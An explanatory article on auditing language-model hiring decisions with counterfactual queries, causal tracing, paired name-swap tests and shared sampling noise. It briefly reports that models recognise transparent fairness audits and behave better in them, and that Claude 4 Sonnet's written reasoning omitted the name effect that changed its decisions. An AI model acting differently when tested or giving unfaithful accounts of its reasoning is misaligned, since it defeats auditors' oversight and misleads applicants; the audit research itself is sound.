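# Causal tracing and counterfactual queries as checks on language model decisions

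## What does it mean to check a decision by changing something and running the model again?

Counterfactual queries and causal tracing are methods for finding out why a language model gave a particular answer. Firms now use language models to sort job applications, and a rejected applicant, an auditor or a regulator may want to know what the rejection depended on. In both methods, the investigator changes something, runs the model again and compares the outputs. In a counterfactual query, the investigator changes the input, for instance by submitting the same application under a different name. In causal tracing, the investigator changes the numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer.

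An investigator can apply causal tracing and counterfactual queries to a finished model without retraining or redesigning it. This matters because a firm that screens applicants has often bought or rented its model. But the investigator then has to work with whatever internal organisation training produced, which no engineer designed to be inspected.

### From an application to a yes or no

Suppose the firm gives a model a job description and an application and instructs it to answer Yes or No: should this candidate get an interview? The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer revises these lists in a series of layers, often several dozen. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022),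 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the revision as a sum:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$. The layer takes the state from the layer below and adds $a$ from its attention block and $m$ from its feed-forward block, also called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

Attention carries information from one token to another. Each attention block contains several heads. For a given token, a head computes weights over that token and the tokens before it, then brings in the weighted average of their states. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Since tokens draw only on earlier tokens, anything the model has computed about the candidate's work history must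 reach the last token of the prompt before it can affect the answer.

At the top of the stack the model converts the last token's final hidden state into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. For the screening question two of those scores matter, and the difference between them is a convenient measure of the decision. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, use it in their study of résumé screening by three small open models:

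$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{No})$$

The odds of Yes against No are $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the logit difference. A difference of 0.2 gives Yes about 55% of the two answers' combined probability, and a difference of 4 gives it about 98%. If the model always prints the higher-scoring word, both candidates get a Yes, and a tester who sees only that word cannot tell the borderline case from the secure one.

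The logit difference can be used for any pair of answers. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prompt that begins "The nurse said that", after which a model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, which moved the logit difference of "he" over "she" from about −2.0 to about +2.6.

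### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies his scheme to language models. Evidence at one level does not by itself answer a question at the next.

Association is the lowest level. The firm's records might show that the model rejects applications with a two-year employment gap more often than others. The gap may cause the rejections, but it is equally possible that candidates with gaps tend to have less experience and the model responds only to experience. The same limit applies inside the model. An investigator can often train a small classifier to detect an employment gap from the hidden states, but this establishes only that the information is there, not that the model uses it.

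Intervention, the second level, means changing one factor, leaving the rest alone, and measuring how the rejection rate changes over many applications. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models this way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, using 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real job postings. The profiles in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in the name, which came from a list of distinctively Black or White names. Each model had to answer with a single word. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White-coded names. Among the models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names, by up to 3.01 points, and none significantly favoured White-coded names. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models.

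An intervention tests only the factor that the tester chose to change. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that models favour female and Black candidates and penalise disabled ones, and an audit that changed only names would have missed the disability penalty. The result also depends on the rest of the prompt. When Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a real company's name, location and culture description to a plain screening prompt, the racial gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2% to 11%, even though both prompts contained the same instructions against bias.

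The rejected applicant's third question is counterfactual: would *this* application have passed if one thing in it had been different? She can't learn that from an average. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two halves of a pair in 1,396 cases, a flip rate of 5.8%. Only the White-coded name got a yes in 953 of those cases, and only the Black-coded name did in 443. These flips partly cancel out, leaving the 2.12-point gap. Four newer models had no significant racial gap, yet each changed its answer on at least 547 pairs. For those candidates, the name made the difference. It is harder to say whether race did, because every pair compared a White-coded name with a Black-coded one, and some of the flips may have happened with any change of name.

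### Why the same run can happen twice

With people, we usually can't observe what would have happened if one thing had been different. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A doctor who gives a patient drug A can't see how that patient would have fared on drug B instead. Field experiments on hiring have the same difficulty. Economists have sent employers tens of thousands of fictitious applications under different names, but they can measure only a difference in averages, because no recruiter can read the same application under a second name with no memory of the first reading.

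Vig and colleagues point out that an investigator can produce a model's output for the same input under any intervention. The weights stay the same between runs, and the first run does not affect the second. But models often choose their words partly at random, so testers set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero. Even then, hosted services can give varying answers, because shared hardware may round its arithmetic differently from one request to the next. Anyone testing a borderline application should therefore first run it several times unchanged.

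Joshi and colleagues are stricter about what counts as an answer to the third question. In Pearl's account a counterfactual takes three steps: infer the background conditions behind what actually happened, make the change, and work out the result with those conditions fixed. On their view most experiments that edit hidden states carry out only the second step, and so supply evidence about interventions which researchers then describe in counterfactual language. They went through 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could bear a stronger reading than the evidence supported. (Language models did the annotation, so the figure is a rough one.)

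The strict demand that everything else stay the same seems fairly easy to meet when the tester edits the text of an application. She has the whole input, the weights do not change, and if she also controls the randomness, there is little background left to infer. It is less obvious what "everything else the same" should mean when she edits a hidden state, because the later layers recompute their own states from the altered one. Joshi and colleagues leave it as an open problem when such an edit amounts to a true counterfactual.

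### What the edit stands for

A rerun shows what the model does with the edited text, but not whether the edit matches the question the tester wanted to ask. She could remove the employment gap by extending the previous job, which gives the candidate two more years of experience, or by moving the earlier jobs forward in time, which makes the candidate look two years younger. The model will return a definite answer either way, and the two answers may differ.

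Human attributes such as race are worse in this respect, because an application contains only signals of them. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. Several models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates. Karvonen and Marks concede that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus, and that their edit cannot separate these from race. Their best evidence that race affected the decisions comes from inside the models. They derived a numerical direction for race from a separate set of synthetic texts, and the preference shrank when they neutralised that direction in the hidden states. This is decent evidence, but a similar problem applies to the direction, because we have to trust that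 it represents race and little else.

Fuentes and Mueller report results that give some reason for caution about such checks. They derived an "expertise" direction by averaging hidden states over sentences from self-described experts and subtracting the average for self-described novices. In Gemma-2-2B, adding this direction to the hidden states raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it cut the rate to 24.8%, as the label would suggest. The direction also moved the hiring rate up and down in Llama-3-8B, but there the candidates whom the model rejected often scored *higher* on expertise than those it accepted. It is therefore doubtful that this direction is what normally separates a yes from a no in Llama-3-8B, even though changing the hidden states along it changed the decision.

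### Edits outside, edits inside

Editing the input shows that the decision depends on some feature of the application, while editing a hidden state can show which parts of the network carry that dependence. The standard illustration, which Vig and colleagues take from Pearl, is a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which in turn affects their recovery. The drug affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a network, the mediators are hidden states, attention heads or single numbers within a state. An investigator can set one of them to the value it had in another run while keeping the input the same. Causal tracing does this systematically, over many layers and tokens.

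The checks an investigator can run depend on her access to the model. Counterfactual queries need only black-box access, which means access to the model's outputs, and Gao and colleagues reached all their models through commercial interfaces. Causal tracing requires access to the weights and hidden states, known as white-box access. Karvonen and Marks edited the inputs of GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but could edit hidden states only in models whose weights are public. If a provider discloses probabilities along with the answer, an outsider can also compute the logit difference.

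White-box access can reveal differences that outputs do not show. Fuentes and Mueller found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups, but the candidates' internal scores did differ by group. These results are not enough to conclude that the outputs concealed a bias. With 111 résumés, a gap of the two or three points that Gao and colleagues measured would be hard to detect, and an internal difference that changes no decision has so far harmed nobody. The internal difference does suggest where a different prompt might produce a disparity in hiring decisions.

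Asking the model for its reasons is easier than changing the input and running it again, but the reasons may not reflect how it reached the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the output. A system can learn from human examples to write convincing reasons that have no connection to its own workings. Where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of them. The reasons it gave may have played some part, since a candidate can lack experience and the name can still tip the decision. Someone reading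 only the explanation would not have learned of the name's effect, which appeared when the two runs were compared.

### Where the methods come from

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces causal work on networks back to the philosopher David Lewis. In 1973 Lewis defined causal dependence by counterfactuals, so that one event depends on another if it would have occurred had the other occurred, and would not have occurred had the other not. Pearl's 2001 paper on direct and indirect effects, which built on work by James Robins and Sander Greenland, made it possible to measure how much of an effect passes through a mediator. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell applied counterfactuals to automated decisions about people. They proposed telling a rejected applicant the smallest change to her data that would have led to a different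 result, without looking inside the model. Research on the internals of language models built on Pearl's approach. In 2020 Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias, and in 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find which hidden states a model relies on when it completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

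## How do you find out what would have changed the answer?

A tester with black-box access can check a rejected application in two ways. She can run a fixed-change query, in which she chooses an edit in advance, such as replacing the applicant's name, and checks whether the answer is still No. She can also run a search query, in which she looks for the smallest edit that changes the No to a Yes.

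Auditors mostly need fixed-change queries, because discrimination law already lists factors that should make no difference. A rejected applicant may find a search query more useful, since it could show her what to work on. A negative result is also more informative in a fixed-change query. If a new name leaves the answer unchanged, the tester knows that this name made no difference on that application. A search that finds nothing shows little, because an untried edit might have changed the answer.

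### The smallest change that flips the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote the search query in 2017 as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original application, $x'$ is an edited version, $f(x')$ is the model's score for the edited version and $y'$ is the score the applicant needs. The squared term grows as the score gets further from $y'$. The distance $d$ grows as the edit gets bigger, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the squared term relative to the distance. In practice the search raises $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to $y'$. Without the distance term, the search could return any successful application, including one from a different candidate.

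Wachter and her co-authors had tables of numbers in mind, such as incomes and exam scores. To compare columns with different units, they divided the change in each column by that column's typical spread and added up the results. Suppose candidates' experience typically varies by three years and their skills test scores by ten points. Three more years of experience then count as a distance of 1, and five more points on the test as 0.5. If either change would secure the interview, the search returns the five extra points because their distance is smaller.

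Text has no columns, so Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, define distance as edit distance, roughly the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. They ask the model for a minimally edited review that would get the opposite label, rather than solving the optimisation problem, and then submit the edited review to see whether the label changes. One of their examples turns "neither affordable, nor of good quality" into "both affordable, and of good quality". Models may or may not be good at proposing such edits, but the second run can test any edit, whatever its source.

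Edit distance is a poor measure of how much an application has changed. Changing "2 years of experience" to "9 years of experience" replaces one character, while rewording a sentence without altering its meaning may replace fifty. An edit that flips the answer from No to Yes is also not necessarily the smallest one that would do so. The tester can trim it by undoing each part in turn, running the model again, and keeping only the parts whose removal returns the answer to No, but a smaller edit of a different kind may still exist.

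### A paired audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the firm's model responds to racially distinctive names. Before she runs anything, she writes down the factor, the number of pairs and the statistical test, because an auditor who looks at the results first can usually find some comparison that appears to show a bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) fixed their main test before collecting any answers.

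She then makes two copies of each application, one with a White-coded name and one with a Black-coded name. The name has to change everywhere, including the email address, and nothing else may change. A program can confirm this by listing every character that differs. If an edit changes the meaning, such as by closing an employment gap, a person has to read both copies and ask what else a recruiter would infer from the change.

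The audit also needs some edits that should change the answer. If a model's answer stays the same when a mandatory qualification is removed, we learn very little from seeing it stay the same when the name is changed. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built 210 résumés for 14 jobs, each with a known pattern of required and preferred qualifications. Fifteen specialists checked the hiring criteria and confirmed which version of a résumé should rank higher.

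The auditor sends each copy in a fresh conversation with the same settings. She also sends some copies twice, so that she knows how often the answer changes when the application does not. Then she counts. These results, for 200 pairs, are invented:

| | Black-coded copy gets Yes | Black-coded copy gets No |
|---|---|---|
| White-coded copy gets Yes | 96 | 18 |
| White-coded copy gets No | 6 | 80 |

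The answer changed in 24 pairs, so the flip rate is 12%. The White-coded copies got a Yes in 114 cases out of 200 and the Black-coded copies in 102, which makes the net effect 6 percentage points. The 176 pairs with matching answers contribute nothing to that difference. McNemar's test therefore uses only the flips. If names had no systematic effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Call the two counts $b$ and $c$. Their difference would then have a mean of zero and a variance of $b+c$, which gives the statistic

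$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(18-6)^2}{24} = 6.0$$

Chance alone would produce a value this large about one time in seventy. Gao and colleagues use a more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which lowers the statistic to about 5.0. Chance would produce a value that large about one time in forty. Both versions give decent evidence of an effect, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 11 points. If the auditor had tested ten unrelated factors, she would have had about a 13% chance of seeing at least one value of 6.0 or more by luck.

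The test assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues had four pairs for each job posting, and if a posting is hard for the model to judge, its decision may flip in all four. They therefore repeated the analysis by resampling whole postings, and their conclusions held.

A model can flip more often than another yet have a smaller net effect. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models without a significant racial gap in the audit by Gao and colleagues, flipped on 7.4% of pairs, 871 in favour of the White-coded name and 904 in favour of the Black-coded one. Gemma-4-31B flipped on only 2.3% of pairs, but 193 of those flips favoured the White-coded name and 354 the Black-coded one. A regulator looking for group discrimination would worry more about that model, but an applicant who wanted a decision that didn't depend on her name would be better off with Gemma.

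### When the model draws its answer at random

Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, but a firm may run its model at a higher temperature, in which case an audit at zero does not test the system that applicants face. At a higher temperature, sampling alone can flip the answer. If the probability of a Yes is 90% regardless of the name, two independent runs will still disagree 18% of the time ($2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$).

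The remedy is to use the same random draws in both runs. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a construction called the Gumbel-max trick:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_t\,(\ell_t + U_t)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the logit of token $t$, already divided by the temperature, and $U_t$ is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution separately for each token in the vocabulary. Adding $U_t$ to $\ell_t$ and picking the token with the largest sum selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. All the randomness is in $U$, so a tester can save $U$ from the first run and reuse it in the second.

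Suppose that Yes leads No by 2.2 under the original name, which gives Yes a probability of 90%, and by 1.7 under the new name, which gives it 85%. The model prints No whenever the noise favours No by more than the lead. If both runs share their noise, the answers differ only when the noise falls between 1.7 and 2.2, which happens in 5% of draws, and they always change from Yes to No. With independent noise, the answers differ in 22% of pairs, with 13.5% going from Yes to No and 8.5% from No to Yes. The net effect is 5 points in both designs, but independent noise makes it harder to detect by adding flips that have nothing to do with the name.

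*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proved the general result for two models answering the same prompt. Sharing the noise leaves the expected difference between their scores unchanged and lowers its variance whenever the two scores tend to rise and fall together. On standard benchmarks, this led to the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. The variance formula also applies to one model answering two prompts. In the example above, shared noise cuts the number of pairs needed by about 78%.

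A tester who runs the model herself can sometimes keep the randomness the same in both runs just by giving them the same random seed. This takes more care if she changes a word in the middle of an answer and lets the model continue, because the random draws then no longer line up with the tokens. Chatzi and colleagues therefore store the state of the random number generator at every token and restore it in the second run.

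If nobody saved the noise, it may still be possible to infer plausible values from the text the model wrote. Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise values at random from those that would have led the model to write that text, then use them to generate the alternative. Drawing the noise this way is the first of the three steps in Pearl's account of a counterfactual. The method needs the logits for the whole vocabulary, which a rejected applicant is unlikely to have. Ravfogel and colleagues used it to compare a model before and after they changed the model itself, but comparing two prompts involves the same inference.

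Chatzi and colleagues used shared noise to look for bias that group comparisons miss. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct generate 114 fictional census records, then switched each person's sex and regenerated what followed. Median income was the same for men and women in the original records. But the generated income usually stayed the same or fell when a man became a woman, and usually stayed the same or rose when a woman became a man. This happened both when occupation and the other details were held fixed and when they could change too, though the effect varied more from person to person when they could change. Anyone auditing a hiring model also has to choose whether to hold other details fixed when changing one part of an application would naturally affect another.

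Long answers are harder to compare. In another test, Chatzi and colleagues renamed the captain in a story from Lyra to Maeve and reused the noise. The opening stayed the same word for word, but Lyra ended up in regret and Maeve got her lost love back. Each changed word alters the context for every word after it. A screening model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict could diverge in the same way.

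### How much the sampler decides

Shared noise doesn't determine what would have happened to a particular applicant, because two samplers with identical token probabilities can produce different tokens when the same draw is reused with a different prompt. In the example where the chance of a Yes is 90% for the original application and 85% for the edited copy, the flip rate could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, depending on how the sampler links the two runs. The Gumbel-max construction gives the minimum, 5%. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this construction always raises the probability of the token the model actually produced. If the original application got a Yes, the chance of a Yes for the edited copy rises from 85% to about 94%.

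If the firm's software samples this way, the construction simply describes the system. Corvelo Benz and colleagues report that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, does so. With a hosted model, the tester often can't know or control the sampler, but she can run both versions many times and compare how often each gets a Yes. This measures the net effect for this application without assuming anything about shared noise, but it can't show which answer the model would have given on the day.

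### What recent audits found

Recent audits suggest that the way a tester asks for a decision can matter as much as the name on the résumé. Roy and colleagues gave four models their 210 résumés and asked for the judgement in six ways: a yes or no, a grade, a numerical score, an assessment of each qualification, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking. They found little or no bias from names associated with race, ethnicity or, in India, caste. But when a model had to choose between two candidates, the order in which they appeared significantly changed the choice. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did, which makes sense because a pass-or-fail answer changes only when a candidate crosses the threshold.

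Vohra and Ravikiran reached a similar result with 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage. They did not replicate a published finding that the same group gained when models rated applicants and lost when models ranked them. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, although the rating advantage kept its direction at about half the published size. The benefit of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured.

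These null results and the significant gaps that Gao and colleagues found do not refute each other. Gao and colleagues had 24,024 pairs per model, enough to detect a gap of well under one point. The audit with null results spread 40,000 requests over five models and three domains, which gives about 2,700 requests, or at most 1,350 pairs, for each model in each domain. At Gemma-4-31B's rates, 1,350 pairs would produce about 31 flips with a difference of 9 between the two directions, which is not significant. The questions in the two audits also differed. A firm that wants to know about its own system should test the prompt and answer format it uses.

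Some published flip rates are hard to interpret. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They ran each question once without a demographic label and six times with an opening that described the patient as male or female and as White, Black or Hispanic. The answer differed from the unlabelled version in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). The change rates for individual models ranged from 16.0% for MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B.

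The 20.3% figure does not isolate the effect of race and sex, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7 without fixed seeds and the study does not report how often answers changed when the same question was repeated. If a model gave its most common answer 88.5% of the time and one alternative otherwise, two runs of an unchanged question would disagree about 20% of the time. The study also compares questions that have a demographic label with questions that have none, so it counts any response to the extra sentence as a response to demographics. Comparing the Black and White versions with each other would have been cleaner. The figures are also inconsistent. Each model supplied 900 comparisons, so the six model rates should average 20.3%, but they average 36%.

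Purkayastha and colleagues call their study a stress test, not a clean causal intervention. It does seem to show that some of these models are unstable. The model with the most changes, OpenBioLLM, also had the lowest accuracy, at 55%, and a model that often guesses will change its answer for many reasons. Someone would have to repeat the study with unlabelled reruns to separate the effect of the patient's race from the effect of guessing.

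### From names to concepts

A name is easy to replace. Many other factors an applicant might ask about, such as whether she comes across as experienced or ambitious, are spread over a whole text. Researchers call these factors concepts, and estimate the effect of changing a concept from $c$ to $c'$ by averaging over pairs of texts:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[f\big(x_i^{\,c'}\big)-f\big(x_i^{\,c}\big)\Big]$$

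Here $x_i^{\,c}$ and $x_i^{\,c'}$ are two versions of the same text, and $f$ is the model's output, for example the probability of "Yes". The arithmetic is the same as for names, but the second version is hard to get.

In 2022 Eldar Abraham, Karel D'Oosterlinck and colleagues paid people to rewrite short restaurant reviews, changing what each said about one aspect (food, service, noise or ambience). Their benchmark, CEBaB, contains about 15,000 reviews, many of them rewritten this way. Running a model on both versions of a review gives a direct estimate of how much a change such as bad service lowers the model's rating. Researchers could then score explanation methods by how closely they matched that estimate without access to the rewritten review. But human editing is slow, and a restaurant benchmark is of little help in auditing a hiring system.

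By 2024 Yair Gat and colleagues had language models write the alternative versions, instructing them to change one concept and keep related ones the same. This worked well but required a rewrite for every text. To reduce that work, they trained a system to find an existing text that differs in the chosen concept and is otherwise similar. Matching avoids artificial text but depends on a good match being available.

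Both approaches need someone to choose which concepts to test. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) also try to recover the concepts and diagram how they affect each other and the decision. They first collect the model's answers on a set of texts. The model then reads small batches of examples and proposes concepts that distinguish one answer from another. For each text, it records which answers each concept supports. In a diagnosis task, a headache might count as evidence for both migraine and sinusitis.

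The original texts contain too few combinations of concepts to show which concepts depend on which. So the model rewrites each text in a chain of up to 11 rounds, changing one concept at a time and starting each rewrite from the last version it kept. It keeps a rewrite only if the target concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others changed. If a rewrite fails, the model gets feedback and tries again, up to five times. A causal discovery algorithm then tests which concepts still predict each other once others are known, and draws arrows between them and towards the answer.

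Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied this to three models and three tasks. On synthetic patient descriptions, where they knew which symptoms had generated the text, all three models came up with concepts that matched those symptoms. That is encouraging. There is no known correct diagram of a model's reasoning, so they tested the arrows indirectly, by asking how well the concepts with arrows into the diagnosis predict it:

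| Model | Accuracy from concepts with arrows into the diagnosis | Average accuracy from other sets of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 67% | 61% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67% | 59% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 56% |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. The chosen concepts do better than the alternatives, but they still fail to predict about a third of the model's own diagnoses. The average is also a modest standard to beat, since it includes some very small sets. Predictive accuracy is only evidence of association, even though the data came from interventions.

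The method depends heavily on the model under test, which proposes the concepts, writes the edits and checks whether they worked. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors can spread from one stage to the next, and that they tested only the direct arrows, not the longer chains. In one of their examples, an edit meant to remove sensitivity to light changes "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" to "I feel a strong headache since this morning". The edit also adds that the headache began today, which a doctor would want to know. For now the graph looks more useful for suggesting what to test than for telling an applicant why the model rejected her. An auditor could take an arrow from the graph, write the edit by hand and run a paired audit on it.

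### What a name carries

An audit that changes names measures the effect of names. Parents' income and education influence what they call their children, so a distinctively Black name may also suggest a poorer family, and a model trained on human writing could respond to race, class or both. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) is a résumé study that draws on 320 first names in eight race-and-gender groups. It therefore treats its group labels as shorthand for what the names signal, not as facts about people.

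A large pool of names makes the problem manageable. With 40 names in each group, an auditor can check whether the gap persists among names with similar class associations or whether a handful of names account for all of it. She can also run placebo pairs, in which both copies carry White-coded names, to measure how many decisions flip with any change of name. Vohra and Ravikiran made a similar comparison by varying a hobby instead of race. When asked to compare otherwise identical applications, the models returned a tie every time, whichever detail differed.

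Other signals of race, such as the college networks that Karvonen and Marks used, have different associations besides race. If names, colleges and membership of professional bodies all move the decision in the same direction, class is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern. These comparisons still don't isolate race completely. But an applicant who lost an interview because of her name may not care much whether the model associated her name with race or with class.

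### Edits that no applicant would write

An edited text can be so odd that the model's response to it is a poor guide to how it handles real cases. Purkayastha and colleagues used a fixed template to insert their demographic labels, and in one record the question read "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman", followed by the woman's symptoms. The model's answer changed for four of the six labels on that question. Since the text now described two incompatible patients, the change is hardly evidence of bias.

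A subtler problem is that the model may recognise a fairness test and behave better in it than it does in real use. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always recognise a transparent audit, meaning one that makes little effort to hide its purpose. The test is obvious if the model sees two applications side by side that differ only in the name. Showing one application at a time removes the most obvious clue, and so does starting from real applications.

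Fluent rewrites tend to change more than the tester intended, as the headache example shows. A sensible compromise is to run two versions, one that changes as few words as possible and one that reads like a real application. If both move the decision in the same direction, clumsy wording and stray details are both unlikely explanations. If human readers can't pick out the edited copy, the model probably wasn't reacting to clumsy wording.

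### Several true answers

Unlike a fixed-change query, a search query can have several correct answers. For example, two more years of experience, a professional certificate or a shorter employment gap might each have been enough to get a rejected applicant an interview. If she hears only about the certificate, she will probably conclude that she was rejected for lacking one.

Wachter and her co-authors saw this and suggested giving people several different counterfactuals. That helps, but somebody still has to choose which ones. In 2020 Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out that this choice gives the decision-maker considerable power over what the applicant learns. A firm could mention the certificate and leave out the employment gap because the gap would invite a complaint. A partial safeguard is to publish the distance measure and the search procedure before anyone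 applies, so that the firm can't pick the explanation case by case.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also identified unstated assumptions in such explanations. One is that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant needs two years to gain two more years of experience, and will be two years older by then. Another is that the typical spread of values in a column indicates how hard a value is to change, though five more marks may be easy for one candidate and impossible for another. The explanations also assume that a change won't affect other parts of the applicant's life, that the model will stay the same, and that going beyond the suggested change never makes the outcome worse. Someone told to gain five marks will assume that ten would also work.

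These criticisms mostly concern advice. A tester who wants to know what the current model would have output for an edited application does not need the edit to be achievable. The firm can partly fix the advice by testing a range of values instead of one, to see whether ten marks do as well as five, and by promising to honour the stated result for a fixed period even if it replaces the model.

### When two things matter together

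Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a model rejects anyone with an employment gap and also anyone with a run of very short jobs, and an applicant has both. The answer stays No if you close only the gap or lengthen only the jobs. These two fixed-change queries would suggest that neither factor matters, even though either alone is enough for a rejection. A factor can also matter only in combination with another. An applicant's name, for example, might make no difference on a strong application but change the decision on one with an employment gap.

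Results from Tan and colleagues suggest that overlapping evidence of this kind is common in longer texts. They had GPT-4o pick the three most important words in a review and replace them to reverse its verdict. This flipped the classification of 93% of product reviews, which averaged 11 words, but only 44% of film reviews, which averaged 213 words. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to the rest of a long review, which can outweigh the replaced words. An application several pages long is probably closer to the film reviews.

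A search query can find combinations, because it is free to change several things at once. An auditor using fixed-change queries has to build them in. For two factors she needs four versions of each application: the original, one with each change, and one with both. With the logit difference $\Delta$ as the measure, the interaction is

$$\big(\Delta_{\text{both}}-\Delta_{\text{original}}\big)-\big(\Delta_{A}-\Delta_{\text{original}}\big)-\big(\Delta_{B}-\Delta_{\text{original}}\big)$$

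where the subscripts $A$ and $B$ mark the versions with one change each. The result is zero if the two effects simply add up. With ten yes-or-no factors, 56 versions of an application cover every single change and every pair, while all possible combinations would take 1,024. Language models are cheap enough to run that 56 versions is no great burden, but with 45 pairs to examine, two or three would appear significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone.

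## Can a model say what would have changed its own answer?

A tester can ask the model what would have changed its answer, rather than run 56 versions of an application. This takes one extra message and requires no technical training. The reply is a self-explanation, the model's own account of why it answered as it did.

Suppose a model answers No to an application and explains that it would have answered Yes if the applicant had held a professional certificate. This explanation is a prediction, which the model can make without processing the edited application. If the model still answers No in a second run with the certificate added, the explanation was wrong, even if it sounded sensible.

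### Asking the model for the edit

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports this check on seven models. Each model makes a decision, then proposes an edited input that would have led to the opposite one. The tester submits the edited input in a new conversation so that the first answer can't influence the second.

An edit is valid if it flips the model's decision, and minimal if no smaller edit would have flipped it. Running the model once more on the edited text shows whether the edit is valid, but minimality is hard to check in ordinary text because nobody can try every possible edit.

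Mayne and colleagues used small artificial tables. In one task, the model judged whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and how many bedrooms, bathrooms and floors it had. Only 1,600 combinations were possible, so they could run the model on all of them and look up the nearest one with the opposite answer. In the other tasks, the model used age and education to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, and age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict whether a patient had heart disease.

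They measured how far each valid edit overshot:

$$\text{excess distance} = d(x,x') - d(x,x^{*})$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the model's proposal and $x^{*}$ is the nearest input that flips the decision. The distance $d$ is the average change across all features, with each change measured as a share of that feature's range. The number of bedrooms ranges from one to five, so one extra bedroom is a quarter of the range and, with four features, adds 0.0625 to the distance.

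When the models could propose any edit, they nearly always flipped their own decision. Average validity on the income task was 97%. But the edits were often far too large, as the results for OpenAI's o3 show:

| Task | Excess distance, any edit allowed | Excess distance, smallest edit requested | Nearest flip found, any edit allowed | Nearest flip found, smallest edit requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
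| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4% | 26% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0% | 24% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0% | 18% |

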